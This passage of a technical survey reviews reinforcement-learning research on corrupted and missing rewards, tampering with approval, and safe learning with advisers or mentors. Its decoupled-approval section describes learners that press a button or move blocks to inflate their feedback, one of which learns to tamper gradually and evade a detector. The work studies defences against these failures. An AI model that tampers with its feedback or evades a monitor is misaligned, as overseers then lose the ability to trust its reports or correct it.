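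The result concerns the worst case. On average over its own prior, the Bayesian learner does as well as any learner could, and if that prior is accurate, it may seldom encounter the bad environment. But the prior's accuracy has to come from a source other than the rewards, because the learner can't tell from them which are false.

### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only evidence about a state's reward comes from that state, so if the observed reward in a corrupt state is too high, the learner has no evidence to contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled feedback. In each state, the learner receives either a blank or a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may differ from the current one. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person about the shower.

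Corruption now depends on the learner's state when it receives a report. Any report it receives in a corrupt state may be false, while reports in all other states are either true or blank.

The paper's example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the learner is told in both states that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. If either claim were false, both states would be corrupt, so both claims must be true. An ordinary learner observes each state's reward only in that state. If it sees a 0 in state 1 and a 1 in state 2, it can rule out only the case where both readings are wrong.

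| Feedback | Reports in state 1 | Reports in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | 0 and blank | blank and 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

In general, a learner can find a state's true reward if it gets reports of that reward from one safe state, or from more than 2q states of any kind. In the second case, at most q of the reports are false, so the majority is right. With q = 3, seven states are enough, because at least four reports are true. With six, three matching false reports could tie with three true ones.

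If every state meets one of these conditions, the Bayesian learner's average regret falls to zero, but the proof does not show that this happens quickly. It uses a learner that wanders at random until it has collected every report, which takes at most 4D·A^(2D)·S³ steps in expectation. Here D is the diameter, the expected length of the quickest trip between the two states furthest apart. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, D is 8 and the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, though a learner that planned its route would need far fewer.

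Everitt and colleagues used the rule to compare ways of teaching. With ordinary rewards, a robot can observe a state's reward only from that state, so an unsafe state meets the condition only if q = 0. If a supervisor can assess any situation while the robot is in a secure laboratory, the laboratory is a safe state from which the robot can learn about all the others. Stories about how people behave could also work, since a robot could hear them in many places and they can describe almost any situation.

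Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers the reward from a person's actions, is a borderline case. An action mainly gives information about the states it could lead to, so the learner may be able to learn about a given state from only a few states. In an example with two states, the learner always sees the person choose the action that favours state 2 when both are in state 2. The person may like it there, or the learner's sensor may fail in state 2 while the person is trying to leave and succeeding half the time. Both explanations predict the same movements, and the learner can't find out more from state 1. If it considers sensor faults unlikely, it stays in state 2 forever, with maximum regret if the fault is real.

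### Choosing at random among high rewards

Often the learner has no second source of information. For this case, Everitt and colleagues used quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The learner visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

In the ten rooms, a threshold of 0.6 leaves the five rooms with readings from 0.6 to 1.0. If the highest and lowest readings are swapped, these five rooms have true rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.62. The expected loss is 0.38 per step, compared with 0.9 for the learner that picks the room with the highest reading.

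To bound the regret in general, suppose that m states have an observed reward of at least δ. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing, so the expected true reward is at least δ(1 − q/m). In an easy environment with |S| states, m is at least (1 − δ)|S|. (Corruption could also hide some good states, but each state it hides is one fewer that it can inflate, and the bound still holds.) The expected true reward is therefore at least

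δ (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

Lowering δ makes the list longer, which dilutes the corrupt states but also admits worse ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

With 1,000 states of which 10 are corrupt, the best threshold is 0.9. At least 100 states reach it, so the learner has at least a 90% chance of picking an uncorrupted state with a reward of 0.9 or more. Its expected reward is at least 0.81, and its regret is at most 0.19.

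| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold δ | Average regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Random choice helps in the worst case, where the false rewards are in the states that a maximising learner will seek out. If the corrupt states were scattered at random, random choice would bring no benefit. Everitt and colleagues argue that their examples look more like the worst case, because the false readings at the shower and the lagoon attract the learner.

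The learner also has to randomise over states, because randomising over actions does not give the same protection. Suppose one action leads to a state whose reward is almost 1 and is observed correctly, while many other actions lead to a corrupt state whose observed reward is 1 but whose true reward is 0. A learner that usually picks the best-looking action, and otherwise picks an action at random, ends up in the corrupt state almost every time. A quantilising learner gives each of the two states an equal chance, so it avoids half the loss.

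If a learner can't stay in one state, it has to choose among policies. Choosing among high-scoring policies with equal probability wouldn't be safe, since many of them could be different routes to the same corrupt state. In the general version, the learner groups policies by the states that supply their reward and favours those that get reward from many states. The bound is then often weak, because a learner that has to move between states spends only a small part of its time in any rewarding state. Everitt and colleagues consider this version impractical because it requires estimating the value of every policy.

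They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Learner | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning that favours better actions less strongly (softmax) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
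| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.92 in all three settings, so it did well judged by observed reward alone. All three thresholds let the quantilising learner choose among the same tiles, namely the goals and the corrupt tile. An even choice among them should earn an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to this, but with one goal the learner was on the corrupt tile well over half the time. Everitt and colleagues don't explain why.

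The averages also don't show how much depends on a single draw. With four goals, a quantilising learner should have an 80% chance of staying on a goal permanently and a 20% chance of staying on the corrupt tile.

### Corruption that stands out from its surroundings

A learner can sometimes find the corrupt states from ordinary rewards alone. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually from state to state, while corruption produces isolated spikes. The designer defines a distance between states so that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. If the observed rewards of two states differ by more than this distance, at least one of them is false.

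Suppose five rooms in a row, each one unit from the next, have observed rewards of 3, 4, 5, 11 and 7. The 11 conflicts with all four other rewards, which don't conflict with each other. The algorithm removes states in order, starting with the one that has the most conflicts, until no conflicts remain. Here it removes only the fourth room. It then gives that room the lowest reward that the other observed rewards allow, which is 6 because the fifth room is one unit away and has a reward of 7.

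Mancuso and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states, provided that each corrupt state conflicts with the honest states more than any honest state conflicts with all other states. If some optimal policy also avoids every corrupt state, a policy that is optimal for the corrected rewards is optimal for the true ones.

The condition fails when the readings from corrupt states are consistent with one another. Suppose the same rooms read 3, 4, 11, 12 and 13, and the last three readings are each 6 too high. Each correct reading conflicts with three others, while each false reading conflicts with only two, so the algorithm would remove the two rooms with correct readings and keep the rest.

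The experiments used two five-by-five grids, where tiles were worth between 6 and 10 and the corrupt ones gave an observed reward of 11 instead of 6. A standard learning algorithm collected a true reward of 48 per episode when it learned from the observed rewards. With the corrections it collected 64, the same as when it learned from the true rewards, but it needed about twice as many episodes (57,000 against 31,410 on one grid, 94,380 against 45,310 on the other). The method worked on the second grid even though the best policy there has to cross corrupt tiles, so the theorem about optimal policies didn't apply.

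### When the learner can tamper with its feedback

Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when a learner's actions influence the corruption. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied this question for learners that receive approval, a score for how good an action is, including its later consequences.

Suppose an assistant can do its job, which its supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button also adds 10 to that score. An ordinary learner receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press it.

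In decoupled approval, the learner draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and uses the answer to adjust only the action it asked about. If the assistant presses the button half the time, the average answer is 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about the button. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so the assistant still learns that working is better.

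The general argument is short. Let k be the action that the learner asks about in state s, a(s, k) the supervisor's honest approval, and c the amount that tampering adds. The learner changes its policy π in proportion to

(a(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)

where the gradient is the direction that makes k more likely. Since c doesn't depend on k, its expected contribution is the average of c times the average gradient. That second average is always zero, because making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total. The expected update is therefore the same as if nobody had tampered. Uesato and colleagues proved that a version of Q-learning also converges to the policy with the highest honest approval.

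They tested both versions in a simulated 3D world where an avatar collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the avatar's feedback, and the avatar could push these blocks. A network trained on the true rewards served as the supervisor.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
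| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner that receives the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The last learner had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% roughly shows how often tampering happens by accident. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval itself. Approval already includes later consequences, so these learners maximise only the next score and don't plan to create chances to tamper. Without decoupling, they still moved the blocks when they happened to pass by.

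The detector was a network that penalised tampering and ended the episode when its confidence was high. Uesato and colleagues tested it on an ordinary learner that had never trained against it, and it fired in 98% of episodes. A learner trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

Decoupling gives no such guarantee if an action raises only its own score. Suppose the button adds 10 only to answers about the button. If the assistant presses it half the time, its questions about the button earn 5 on average, while those about working earn 1. If it presses the button less than 10% of the time, questions about the button average less than 1, so working still scores higher. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupled approval may avoid tampering here if the learner initially picks these actions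 rarely, but they leave the proof to future work.

### Rewards that go unobserved

A designer who knows where a sensor fails can discard its readings there, but the learner then sees no reward in those states. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) model this situation in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. Every action still earns a true reward, but a monitor determines whether the learner observes it. The monitor could be a homeowner who is sometimes out, or a set of sensors that covers only some rooms. It has its own states, which the learner can influence, for example by calling the homeowner. The learner should maximise the true reward, observed or not, together with any positive or negative reward from the monitoring itself.

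A hidden reward is different from a reward of zero. Suppose a robot gets a reward of -1 for spilling water when its owner is home, but sees no reward when the owner is out. If it treats the missing reward as 0, it will conclude that spilling water is harmless when nobody is watching. Parisi and colleagues instead have the learner estimate each reward from the occasions when it is visible, and use that estimate when it is hidden. This works because a spill is equally harmful whether or not the owner sees it.

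*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) sets out the conditions under which the method converges to an optimal policy. The learner must be able to keep a table of all states and actions and visit every state as often as it needs to, and each reward must be visible at least some of the time. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing. The definition allows monitors that alter rewards, but the guarantee doesn't, so the theory covers missing feedback but not false feedback.

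Even a truthful monitor can make learning harder. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the learner can turn monitoring on by pushing a button, but it receives a negative reward while monitoring is on. The best policy is not to push the button, but the learner has to push it to discover that policy.

Some rewards may never become visible. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a learner that can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it can never see, which is either another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The learner can never find out from experience whether to go left. They define the best policy as the one that would do best if every permanently hidden reward were as low as possible, so the learner should take the gold.

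Assuming the worst from the start would discourage the learner from trying actions whose rewards are merely hard to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between this cautious policy and seeking out rewards the learner hasn't yet seen. They proved the first bound on how much experience a learner needs in a monitored MDP, and their algorithm learned faster than an earlier one in more than four dozen tests. Mancuso and colleagues also assume the worst about a corrupt state once they have found it, but they can use neighbouring states to work out how low its true reward could be.

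Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced the table of rewards with a neural network, which can estimate a hidden reward from similar visible ones. They simulated a robot that receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one. With the network, the robot came close to the best policy even in environments where a learner with a table could never identify it.

The guesses can also be wrong. A robot that has observed rewards only for watering ferns might conclude that cacti need as much water. To guard against this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several networks, draw N of them at random and improve the policy against the k that predict the worst results. When the networks' predictions differ for an unfamiliar state, the robot acts on the more pessimistic ones.

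### Which assumptions a human teacher could meet

A person could most plausibly provide a few safe states. Designers can choose a small number of settings and have people assess each question carefully there. Under decoupled feedback, one safe setting is enough for every state that people can judge from it. However, a setting is safe only if the equipment works correctly and the people judge correctly.

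The alternative of requiring more than 2q vantage points suits faulty sensors, because their errors depend on where the robot is. But a person's mistaken belief about the shower is the same whichever room the robot asks in, so all the reports could agree and still be wrong. The same applies to people who misjudge behaviour because they see only part of it. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational supervisors probably call for different assumptions.

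Quantilisation works whatever the source of the error, so it also covers human misjudgement, but the designer has to assume a limit on how many states the person misjudges. Suppose the designer expects one corrupt state in 1,000 and sets the reward threshold δ to 0.97. As few as 32 states may reach this threshold. If the person misjudges ten states, the bound on average regret rises from 0.06 to about a third, and if they misjudge 32, every state the agent can pick from may be corrupt.

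Mancuso and colleagues' method may detect a person's isolated mistake if it makes the reward change sharply between similar states. The method is less likely to detect a prejudice, because someone who overrates one kind of room will also overrate similar rooms, making those ratings consistent with one another. The designer also has to know how quickly the true reward can change between states, which is difficult if a teacher is needed because nobody could write that reward down.

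Decoupled approval suits a teacher who becomes more or less generous about every action. If an assistant puts its user in a good mood and the user rates everything more highly, the effect cancels out. But if the assistant persuades the user that one action is good, only that action's score rises, and the effect remains. The method also demands a lot of the teacher, who has to judge actions the learner didn't take and foresee their long-term consequences. The learners in the 3D world trained for about 100 million steps, far too many for a person to score.

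People could come closer to being truthful monitors if they rated only what they had seen and were sure about. The learner would learn more slowly, but it could still find the best policy as long as people rated every kind of action some of the time. The assumption that monitors are truthful fails when a person is sure but wrong, because the learner then records a false reward as a true one.

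## Advisers who take over and may choose badly (from 2017)

Everitt and colleagues assumed that a learner can get from any state to any other, so one bad choice does no permanent harm. But a robot that drives down a staircase may never get back up, and a teacher who only labels actions after the robot has taken them can't prevent this. In another group of models, the teacher therefore recommends actions in advance or takes them for the learner.

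### Why a learner can't handle traps alone

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain the need for help with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". Suppose the sweeping robot comes to two identical doors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 at every step forever. The other leads to a stairwell that it can't leave, where it earns 0. If the robot takes the left door with probability p, its expected loss over T steps is

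- (1 − p)(T − 1) if the good room is on the left
- p(T − 1) if it is on the right

The two losses add up to T − 1, so in one of the two cases the robot loses at least half of that, or about 500 over 1,000 steps. Everitt and colleagues' No Free Lunch theorem has a similar proof that uses false rewards. Here the robot loses because it can't go back, even though every reward is correct.

Most theory avoids this problem by assumption. UCBVI starts afresh in every episode, and other analyses assume that the learner can always recover. A third approach compares the learner with the best policy from the learner's current state. By that measure, a robot at the bottom of the stairwell has no regret, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. If none of these assumptions is acceptable, the learner needs outside help, such as a list of forbidden actions or a teacher it can ask.

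### Teachers who save time

Two earlier lines of work used advice to speed up learning in tasks without permanent traps. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) gives the example of a lock with n switches that opens at only one setting. A learner on its own may need 2ⁿ attempts, about a million for 20 switches, while a teacher can show it the setting in one demonstration.

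Giving demonstrations takes the teacher effort, so the learner should request only those it needs. In Walsh and colleagues' method, the learner either predicts the result of an action or reports that it can't. It treats every unknown result as if it brought the highest possible reward, which leads it to try those actions. It also discovers its overoptimistic predictions by acting on them. It can't discover overly pessimistic predictions this way, because it never tries an action that it wrongly predicts will fail.

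Before each episode, the learner tells the teacher how much reward it expects, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if this is well below what the teacher would earn. Suppose the teacher's policy is worth 10, the learner should come within 2 of that, and a correct estimate is one that is accurate to within 1. The teacher then steps in if the learner expects less than 9. If the learner expects 9 or more and its estimate is correct, it will earn at least 8. If it wrongly expects 12, it will soon learn from the reward it receives that the estimate was too high. Walsh and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of pessimistic mistakes, the required accuracy and confidence, and 1/(1 − γ).

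A teacher's bad choices do little damage here because a demonstration still shows the learner real transitions and rewards. The learner may end up with a better policy than the teacher's, but the theorem only guarantees one that is nearly as good.

Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, measured how much a bad adviser costs. Their learner asks several teachers what to do in each state and records the majority answer. It then follows a mixture of this advice and its own policy, which it learns with an existing algorithm called REGAL.C. The regret bound is the one for REGAL.C alone, multiplied by

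1 − β + κβ

Here β is the weight of the advice in the mixture, and κ is the teachers' regret divided by the regret of REGAL.C alone. Advice lowers the bound only if κ is less than 1. With β = 0.5, for example, teachers with κ = 0.2 reduce the bound to 0.6 times its usual size, while teachers with κ = 3 double it.

However, κ isn't a fixed property of the teachers. A teacher who makes the same mistakes forever loses a constant amount per step, while REGAL.C's regret grows roughly with the square root of time. Suppose the teachers lose 0.01 per step and REGAL.C alone would lose 10√T.

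| Steps | Teachers' regret | REGAL.C's regret | κ | Multiplier with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 5.5 |

The same teachers help a beginner but hold back an expert, so Zhan and colleagues reduce the weight of the advice over time. In their experiments, the weight halved in each of ten rounds, ending at 1/1024. But β in the theorem is the smallest weight in any round, so even perfect teachers would improve the theorem's bound by only 0.1%.

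The measured benefit was much larger. In three small tasks, a learner with ten optimal teachers performed about as well as the best policy. With teachers who advised at random or always recommended the worst action, it did worse than REGAL.C without advice, though it could still eventually learn the best policy. It could recover because the theorem and the tasks exclude permanent traps like the stairwell, where following bad advice once would be enough to cause irreversible harm.

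### Handing over the decision

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) does allow traps. At any step, the learner can choose an action itself or let an adviser choose and watch what the adviser does. The learner also sees the rewards.

The adviser doesn't need to be good at the task. Kosoy measures value as an average reward per step, discounted by γ and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On this scale, missing a single reward of 1 costs at most 1 − γ, which shrinks to nothing as γ approaches 1 and the learner plans further ahead. A trap costs a fixed amount however far ahead it plans. A "sane" adviser has to meet two conditions in every state:

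- The adviser never takes an action that loses long-term value.
- With probability greater than ε, the adviser takes a best action (to be exact, one whose total loss of reward vanishes as γ approaches 1).

Suppose a machine has three unlabelled buttons. One breaks the machine, so that it gives a reward of 0 forever, one gives 0 for that press only, and one gives 1. An adviser who never breaks the machine, but presses the button that gives 0 95% of the time and the button that gives 1 5% of the time, is sane for any ε below 0.05. This adviser would earn an average of 0.05 per press alone, while the learner can earn almost 1.

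The learner starts with N hypotheses about the environment, one of which must be true, and it knows how the adviser would behave under each. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and works out the best action under it. It takes this action only if the adviser might also take it under every hypothesis that is still plausible. Otherwise, it looks for another action that passes a similar test, and if there is none, it lets the adviser decide.

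With three buttons there are six hypotheses, one for each order. At first any button could be the trap, so the learner has to delegate. If the adviser presses the middle button and the reward is 0, that button can't be the trap, because the adviser never presses the trap, and the reward shows that it isn't the best button either. Two hypotheses remain, each with a different one of the other buttons as the trap. The learner can't safely try either button, so it keeps delegating until the adviser presses one of them, which takes 20 delegations on average. From then on the learner presses that button itself.

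Both conditions matter in this example. The adviser's press proves that a button is safe only because the adviser never presses the trap, and the learner would never press the best button if the adviser had no chance of pressing it first.

In general, the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of ln N / (δε), where δ is the probability below which the learner drops a hypothesis. A higher δ means fewer delegations but a greater risk of dropping the true hypothesis. That risk is at most (N − 1)δ.

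The loss of value per step is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), which corresponds to a total regret of order n^(3/4) over n steps. Sixteen times as many steps therefore produce eight times the regret and half the average loss per step. With correct rewards and no traps, total regret grows only as the square root of the number of steps.

A later version of the bound also includes the other quantities. The loss is at most a constant times

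((1 − γ) · N⁶ ln N · τ / ε)^(1/4)

where τ reflects how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run pattern. Halving ε therefore raises the bound by only 19%, while doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples it or worse. An adviser who rarely does the right thing costs the learner much less than a long list of possible worlds.

Kosoy also allows corrupt states, in which neither the adviser nor the reward is reliable. This requires that the adviser stay out of these states and that some nearly optimal action also avoid them. The learner never has to identify the false rewards, because it only goes where the adviser might have gone.

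### Advisers who can't prevent a disaster themselves

A sane adviser already knows how to avoid every catastrophe, so the theorem doesn't cover a learner that has to prevent a catastrophe its adviser can't. A further version of the model relaxes this condition by dividing the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. In dangerous states, each step may carry a small probability δ of disaster (a different δ from the one above), and the adviser may also make a disastrous choice with about that probability. In safe states, the adviser still can't lose any long-term value.

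Suppose that only a secret code of n binary digits can disarm a device, which explodes with probability δ at every step. The adviser can more or less recognise the code but can't find it, and types and deletes digits at random. When a complete code is on the screen, the adviser enters it with probability ε if it is correct and only with probability δ if it is wrong, and otherwise deletes a digit.

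With n = 40 there are about a trillion codes. If δ is 1/n⁵, about one in 100 million, the device will almost certainly explode before the adviser comes across the right code. The learner has a short list of candidate codes. It can type one, let the adviser decide whether to enter it, and move on to the next if the adviser keeps deleting digits.

The loss in this version is at most of the order of

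δ τ^(1/4) (1 − γ)^(−3/4)

where τ is now the expected time that the best policy needs to reach safety. This simplified form applies when disasters come much sooner than the learner's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the best policy reaches safety well within that horizon. With τ = n and 1 − γ = 1/n⁶, the formula gives n^(−1/4), so the learner's chance of disaster goes to zero as the code gets longer, while the adviser's goes to one. But it goes to zero slowly. For n = 40, n^(−1/4) is 0.4, and it falls to 0.1 only at n = 10,000, even before the unknown constant.

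### Objections to the adviser

In an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy studied a learner that sees no rewards. Its adviser usually prefers better actions but has some chance of taking any action, including a fatal one. A commenter, Tom, objected that this adviser would sometimes fall into a trap, and that any fixed chance of this makes regret grow in proportion to time.

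Kosoy replied that the chance isn't fixed, because the theorem requires the adviser to be more careful when the planning horizon t is longer. In a three-button example like the one above, the probability of pressing the trap has to shrink faster than e^(−t^(2/3)), which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for t = 1,000. This answers the mathematical objection, but people don't become that careful just because a job is long. The merely sane adviser may be much worse at the task, but has to avoid traps with certainty.

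If the learner delegated every time, it would earn only about half of the possible reward, because the adviser in this example presses the useless button almost as often as the best one. Instead, the learner delegates in about t^(2/3) rounds, sees which button the adviser presses most often, and presses that button from then on.

Another commenter asked why anyone should expect such an adviser to exist. A person may have to understand much of the learner's plan to judge whether an action is catastrophic. If a learner is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and hands control to someone who knows nothing about reactors, that person may not act sanely, even if they would never have started such a project alone.

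Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem and suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning. The learner imitates what the adviser might do, so it would have to keep the diary too, and the adviser could read it before taking over. An adviser who wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation wouldn't let the learner build one without an explanation either. The commenter pointed out that this amounts to making the learner's reasoning transparent. Kosoy accepted the comparison but argued that the transparency would follow from the learning method, without a separate technique. No theorem covers the diary yet.

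Michael Cohen raised a different objection to the post on sane advisers: that its theorem applies only where the learner can get from any state to any other. That would exclude traps and leave little of the result. He based this on a proof that assumes every state is reachable, but the proof only requires that every state be reachable from the start. The good room and the stairwell both are, although the robot can't get from one to the other. This condition doesn't limit the theorem, because dropping states that the learner can never reach doesn't change its problem.

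A more serious limitation is that the adviser must know the true environment well enough to avoid its traps. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also covers advisers who only have beliefs about the environment. If the learner expects those beliefs to be well calibrated, it approaches the policy that is best according to them. The learner will therefore go through the wrong door if the adviser believes that door leads to the stairwell. Kosoy argues that nobody could expect more, because no learner can discover by experiment which door is the right one.

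### Asking only in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues drop the list of hypotheses and allow infinitely many states. Their learner can ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the current state. It learns only from these answers and doesn't use rewards. Regret is the difference between the mentor's expected total reward and the learner's when both start from the same state.

The central assumption, local generalisation, is that an action the mentor takes in one state is about as safe in similar states. States are points in n-dimensional space. If the learner in state s copies what the mentor would do in s′, the chance of disaster differs from that of the mentor's own choice in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also suit a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the state representation must place these two spots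 far apart.

At each step, the learner guesses what the mentor would do. If the mentor has taken that action in a state within distance d of the current one, the learner takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its guesses.

For one dimension and a million steps, the method sets d at 0.001. If L is 1, each wrong guess adds at most 0.001 to the chance of disaster. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the learner makes about 32 wrong guesses, which add about 0.032 in total. A disaster can lose at most the reward from all million steps, so the regret is about 32,000, or 3% of the steps. Over a longer run, d is smaller, and the total added risk falls towards zero even though the learner makes more guesses.

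In general, both the regret and the number of requests grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Both are sublinear, so the average loss and the share of steps on which the learner asks go to zero. The exponent approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

| Dimensions | Growth | Share of a million steps | Increase in T that halves the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% | 16 times |
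| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10% | 64 times |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 4.2 million times |

An image or a patient's medical record has far more than ten dimensions, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that collecting examples in advance could reduce the number of requests.

The theorem covers MDPs with any kind of trap, but it doesn't hold for every MDP and every mentor. Local generalisation must hold, and the learner must observe the state fully and measure distances correctly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. The learner must also know a limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. Either the environment must not concentrate too heavily on a few states, or the policy class must meet a stricter limit on its complexity.

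### When the mentor is wrong

The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the learner inherits its mistakes. If the mentor takes the door to the stairwell, a learner that follows it has no regret by this definition. The learner's regret against the best policy is its regret against the mentor plus the mentor's regret against the best policy. If the mentor loses 0.1 per step, the theorem allows the learner to lose 0.1 per step forever. Kosoy's learner can do better than its adviser because it sees rewards, but only if the adviser avoids every trap and sometimes takes a best action.

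Some mistakes also break the assumptions. Suppose a doctor correctly orders an operation for a patient with a 3 mm spot but sends a patient with a 3.1 mm spot home, and both need the operation. Applying the second decision to the first patient would be disastrous, although the two cases are almost identical, so local generalisation fails. The assumptions therefore allow a mentor to make mild errors anywhere, but not serious errors that appear abruptly between similar states.

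The model also requires the mentor to give the same answer whenever the same state comes up. Systematic errors can meet this requirement, but random slips don't. After a slip, the learner records the harmful action as one the mentor takes in that state. If it later guesses the same action in a similar state, it finds the record and takes the action without asking the mentor.

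## Rewards flipped at random at a fixed rate (from 2018)

Random slips are hard to undo in advice that a learner hears once and then follows. They do less harm in a numerical reward, because the learner can average many reports, but the average may still be biased. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, worked out how to remove that bias. In their model the true reward takes one of M values, and the probability of each report depends only on the true value. A table of these probabilities, the confusion matrix, has a row for each true reward and a column for each observed one. For a teacher with ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3 it looks like this:

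| | Teacher reports 0 | Teacher reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| True reward 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The average report is 0.1 in the top row and 0.7 in the bottom row. Both averages lie on the line given earlier for rewards of 0 and 1:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ₊ + J r*

Gupta and Joshi note that J is also the determinant of the matrix, which here is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6.

### When the best policy stays the same

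Suppose that the task never ends and the error rates are the same everywhere. Every step then adds ρ₊ to the average reward, whatever the learner does, and discounting turns this into the same total for every policy:

observed value = ρ₊ / (1 − γ) + J × true value

With γ = 0.95, the teacher above adds 2.0 to the value of every policy and shrinks the true differences in value between policies to 60%. If J is positive, the ranking of policies doesn't change, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem then guarantees that Q-learning finds the best policy from the uncorrected reports.

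*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* gives this kind of change, a positive scaling plus a constant, as an example of one that leaves the best policy unchanged. But that holds only if every policy receives the constant the same number of times, and the learner's behaviour often affects how many steps an episode lasts.

Suppose a robot can finish a task at once for a true reward of 1, which ends the episode, or linger for a true reward of 0 at every step. Finishing earns an average observed reward of 0.7. Lingering earns an average of 0.1 per step, which over an endless episode with a discount factor of 0.95 adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2.0. A learner that maximizes observed reward therefore learns never to finish, even though finishing is truly worth 1, lingering is worth 0, and J is 0.6.

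Lingering earns more than finishing whenever ρ₊ is greater than (1 − γ)(1 − ρ₋), which is only 3.5% here. A teacher who never rejects a success but approves 6% of idle steps has a J of 0.94 and still causes the same failure, because finishing ends the false approvals. If the teacher kept scoring the robot after it had finished, finishing would earn 0.7 + 0.95 × 2.0 = 2.6. This is 0.6 more than lingering earns, and that gap equals the true difference multiplied by J.

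Error rates that vary between states can also reverse a preference. Suppose a robot can tidy either the cellar, where 80% of its attempts succeed, or the hall, where 60% do. The teacher approves 10% of failures in both rooms, but rejects 10% of successes in the hall and 50% in the dark cellar. The average reward is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 for the cellar and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 for the hall. The learner therefore picks the hall, where it succeeds less often, even though J is positive in both rooms (0.4 in the cellar and 0.8 in the hall).

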